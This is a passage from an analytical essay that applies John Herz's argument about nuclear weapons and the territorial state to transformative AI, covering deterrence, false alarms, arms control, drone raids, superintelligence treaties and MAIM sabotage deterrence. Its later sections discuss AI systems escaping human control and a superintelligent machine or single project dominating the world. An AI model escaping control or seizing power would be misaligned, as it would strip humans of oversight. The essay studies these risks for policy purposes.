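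Herz acknowledged in the late 1950s that deterrence had so far succeeded, but in a long footnote to *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* he questioned the reasoning it depends on. Even if both sides want to avoid a suicidal war, neither can be certain that the other is rational, so each has to allow for an irrational attack. Each also knows that the other is making the same allowance, and has to allow for that too. Policy comes to depend on what one side believes the other believes, and so on without end, until "no sane calculations are any longer feasible". Herz doubted that game theory could solve this problem and asked what would happen if more than two powers were involved.

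The earlier example leaves out this problem because it assumes that a government is safe if it does not attack. Suppose the government will lose 1,000 if the enemy strikes first, but can destroy enough enemy missiles by striking first to reduce its loss to 300. It then does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 30 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so if it suspects that the government is close to striking, it has more reason to strike too. The government must then raise its own estimate of the chance of attack, and this mutual fear could lead to war even if both governments want peace.

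Waltz and Jervis answer this version of the problem well by arguing that secure retaliation removes the motive for a pre-emptive attack. If the enemy's missiles are on submarines that nobody can find, striking first does not reduce a government's own losses, so it gains nothing by doing so, however much it distrusts the enemy. This works only while the submarines stay hidden, which better sensors and AI could change. It also does not help if a leader ignores this reasoning or a machine falsely reports an attack.

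Warning systems have falsely reported attacks. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because its sensors had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

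During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. Deudney writes that records released in recent decades show that the crisis came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought, and he stresses the role of luck.

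A defender of deterrence can reply that in every case somebody checked or held back because the consequences would have been so terrible. The long peace does not settle the matter. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would still be 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without a nuclear war is therefore unsurprising at either level of risk, although the difference between them would be very large over the next few centuries.

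The false alarms were dangerous because leaders had only minutes to decide. Giving them more time, as Deudney proposes, would reduce that danger without a world government, so the alarms do not show that only a world government would be safe. Herz's conclusion for policy was also modest. According to van Munster and Sylvest, he thought deterrence had a chance only if each side threatened to retaliate against nuclear attacks alone, because vaguer threats might provoke the war they were meant to prevent.

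### Arms control without a world government

The superpowers began to limit their weapons while they were still enemies. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban crisis, they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it in 2026. This restraint was only partly a free agreement among equals, since American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

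The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 bears most directly on Herz's argument. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to leave almost all of their territory without missile defences, because each feared that the other might be tempted to strike first if it could block retaliation. The world's two strongest states had therefore agreed not to rebuild what Herz called the hard shell, without any authority above them.

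The deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals came at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and strengthen the United Nations. Deudney argues that one-worldist ideas guided his diplomacy with Ronald Reagan, who also hated nuclear weapons. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. This is the closest the world has come to the revolution in attitudes that Herz hoped for. But the failing Soviet economy gave Gorbachev another reason to disarm, and Deudney acknowledges that historians still debate why the Cold War ended.

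Much of this arms control system no longer exists. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. In 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. This would be an attempt to restore what Herz called the state's "hard shell".

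The strategist Colin Gray wrote that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". The treaties of 1963 and 1972 are evidence against this claim, since bitter rivals signed both. The later record supports it better, because the largest cuts came as hostility faded and treaties lapsed as it returned.

Deudney blames the states for failing to maintain the agreements, not arms control itself. This is a fair judgement of the treaties, which reduced the danger while they lasted. But it supports part of the case for a world government, because sovereign states can always stop maintaining an agreement. A world government might make it harder to leave, but only if it could coerce a nuclear-armed member that tried. The treaties needed no such power, and the number of warheads is still less than a fifth of what it was when Gorbachev and Reagan met.

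## Would transformative AI force states to unite or coordinate?

Some people expect transformative AI to end the system of independent states, though nuclear weapons did not. By transformative AI they mean AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. They disagree about how this would happen. AI-guided weapons could reach the interior of any country, AI could create dangers no government can contain alone, or one government or company could get far enough ahead to impose its rules on everyone else. Only AI-guided weapons would deprive states of what Herz called the hard shell. Nobody seems to have applied his argument to AI at any length.

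### Drones inside the frontier

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers as far away as Siberia with drones it had smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks. The Ukrainians had trained the drones' software on photographs of an old Tu-95 bomber in a museum, so that it could recognise the aircraft and its weakest points. Twelve days later Israel launched small drones from inside Iran against radars and missile sites, just before its aircraft arrived. In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026), an essay in The New Atlantis, Stephen Sims argues that such raids change the value of territory.

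Large states have traditionally relied on distance for protection, as Russia did against Napoleon. Sims thinks they no longer can, because a driver can unknowingly carry weapons past the army in a container. He also argues that a state's authority depends partly on keeping its people safe and erodes when the state fails to do so. This is close to Herz's reasoning, although Sims does not mention him.

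But the argument implies that drones should favour smaller political units, not a world government. Gunpowder favoured larger units because its weapons and fortresses were expensive, and drones are cheap. Sims expects governments in places such as Yemen to lose territory to warlords, or to companies that govern as the Hudson's Bay Company did in North America.

He expects strong states to adapt. He predicts that Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will use AI to track everyone inside their borders and stop attacks before they happen, severely harming civil liberties. Herz's new territoriality depended on restraint by outsiders, whereas these states would protect themselves by watching their own people.

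The raids of June 2025 are weak evidence that the state's shell has gone. Sims concedes that the Ukrainian strike did not change the fighting at the front. Each drone carried a small explosive and had to get past customs officers and police, so catching some of them still limits the damage. In this respect the drones are more like Second World War bombers than the hydrogen bomb.

### A danger with no attacker

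The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for global control of dangerous technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with an electric current, some metal and two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to do so, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of eight billion.

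Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably not survive a black ball in what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use the weapon. He considers two remedies, which are much stricter policing within states, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use both, and he does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

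AI could be such a danger if it taught many people to make a pandemic virus, or if a developer lost control of a system more capable than its makers. In the second case there may be no attacker to deter, and the threat of retaliation cannot prevent an accident in another country's laboratory. The realists' main answer to nuclear one-worldism, that deterrence can replace defence, therefore fails in this case. But each laboratory is in the territory of a state that can close it. All the states with capable laboratories would have to restrain them, but they could do this by treaty.

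Several groups have proposed such restraint for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A month later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and track AI chips.

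More calls followed in September 2026. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argued that governments should not wait for another warning. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) took the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. That ban is a useful comparison because its inspectors work in states that remain sovereign.

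A realist would expect governments to suspect one another of cheating. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) accepts that any treaty would be vulnerable because a government could gain so much by breaking it. Suppose a government values keeping the treaty at 100 and winning the race in secret at 1,000, and would lose 500 if inspectors caught it. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 60 per cent. If winning is worth 10,000, that chance must be at least 94 per cent to deter cheating.

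This calculation assumes that the winner can control what it has built. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence would gain nothing by building one, so it has little reason to cheat even if inspection is poor. Coordination depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger. Photographs of Hiroshima showed them what nuclear weapons could do, but they have no similar evidence for superintelligence because nobody has seen one escape human control.

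Governments also care about relative gains. A state may reject an agreement that makes everyone richer if its rival gains more and could turn the difference into military power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could prove how their owners use them, considers a "sovereignty guarantee" to reduce this concern. The leading state would keep developing AI but promise not to build anything that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. According to the study, however, this protects the others only against weapons people can already foresee. By the time unforeseen weapons appeared, the states that had accepted the promise could be too far behind to enforce it.

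### One winner

In 2006 Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. States could create a singleton by agreement, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom considers whether one AI project could instead gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

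The usual explanation is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose one country automates AI research six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times faster. By the time the rival catches up to that point, the leader will have done five years of work at the old pace. It might use this lead to find and disable the rival's missiles. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article, Zweibelson (2026) treats advanced AI as a weapon that exceeds nuclear precedents and wants the "Free World" to win the race.

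World order by this route would be hegemony. The stronger side would use weapons that the weaker could not match, as kings did against castles. In the situation Herz described in the 1950s, both superpowers were exposed. Here the leader would have regained its protection, and only the country left behind would be exposed.

Realists would expect other states to resist by allying against the leading state, stealing its software or threatening war. A lead of a few months may not be enough to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that automated research could turn a small lead into an enormous one, in reply to critics who point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

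Even then, the leader would have to stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney notes that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. This makes early world domination unlikely, though it is much less reassuring for countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally.

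### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten sabotage against a rival that is close to building superintelligence. A government has reason to fear both the rival's success, which could leave it defenceless, and the rival's failure, which could release a system that nobody controls. The sabotage would start with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, move on to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

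Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on a threat to act first, before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. If China bombed an American data centre, it would be attacking the territory of a nuclear power, so the fear of retaliation that protects American cities would also protect the data centre. Threats of cyberattack are more credible, but cyberattacks do less damage.

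Each side would need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, as the trigger. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a state could approach this point in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can make it more capable after training ends.

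Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the demand for precision, but a laboratory can automate its research without any outward sign, whereas everyone would notice a cyberattack that caused a national blackout.

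*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Those proponents hope that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspectors. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs the inspectors to detect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let foreign governments in. This is hard to arrange, since a weakness that one intruder can use is often open to others.

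Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is useful because it gives rivals time to negotiate. They also note that data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A government could still decide that its survival depends on pressing ahead.

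Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down. He gives the first step a 70 per cent chance and each of the others 60 per cent if the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how an argument can seem plausible at every step and still probably be wrong.

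*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A president who does not know that a rival regards a new data centre as grounds for war cannot take the threat into account. The paper does not treat this as a reason to prefer an open race, which also raises the risk of escalation.

### Chips, copies and companies

Inspectors can distinguish most civilian nuclear fuel from bomb material by its enrichment, since power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. AI has no comparable measure. The skill that lets a model find and repair a flaw in a hospital's computers also helps an attacker exploit it. Under a treaty that stopped the most dangerous models, governments would probably also lose some medical research and economic growth, and so give up more than they did by limiting warheads.

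Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. A thief who steals a trained model can make as many copies as he likes, and the owner may not notice the theft. Simon Chesterman writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that nuclear energy requires specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. A treaty could limit those materials at the source, but it could not recall a model already published.

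The machines that train and run the largest models are easier to control. They use enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and they draw as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can therefore count the chips and measure the electricity. A limit on computing power would need regular tightening, though, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it.

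Reliance on data centres also makes territory more important. A government can tax a data centre, cut off its electricity or send soldiers to occupy it. By Leibniz's garrison test, a company with no troops of its own is not sovereign if the state can lawfully do these things. Zweibelson's article opens with an imagined future in which the United States government takes over OpenAI a year after the company announces human-level AI.

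Private companies nevertheless lead the development of AI, whereas they never led the development of nuclear weapons. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford University's index for 2022. He compares the power of technology companies to that of the East India Company, which had its own army. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) expect companies to cooperate and compete with states but not to replace them. India, for example, has said it must have its own "sovereign AI", but many governments with that ambition depend on chips from Nvidia, an American company. A treaty between governments would work only if each could make its own companies comply.

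Chesterman also recalls two earlier plans to put a powerful technology under international control. In the 1930s some internationalists wanted a world air force, partly because aircraft crossed borders so easily, and after 1945 others wanted an international authority over atomic energy. Both plans failed, and more modest bodies to oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy took their place. These cases count against the idea that a technology forces states to unite once it threatens them all.

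### What governments had done by late 2026

Most binding rules on AI were still national or regional. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. China has required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on the most capable models, although California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. According to Chesterman, governments outside the EU have hesitated to pass new laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage, as a realist would predict.

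Binding international agreements had made much less progress. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, but it does not cover national defence, and China took no part in negotiating it. No treaty limited how capable the AI systems people built could be. A United Nations advisory body found that all seven G7 countries belonged to every prominent international initiative it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

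Governments had at least begun to discuss the danger more openly. In September 2026 several leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, but said practical solutions were needed. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) wanted urgent work on international regulation.

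The United States and China made more progress in talks with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that some experts thought the steps were important.

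The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because President Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence, while the Chinese version kept "AI". According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both versions described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had started, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

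The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each had well over a thousand.
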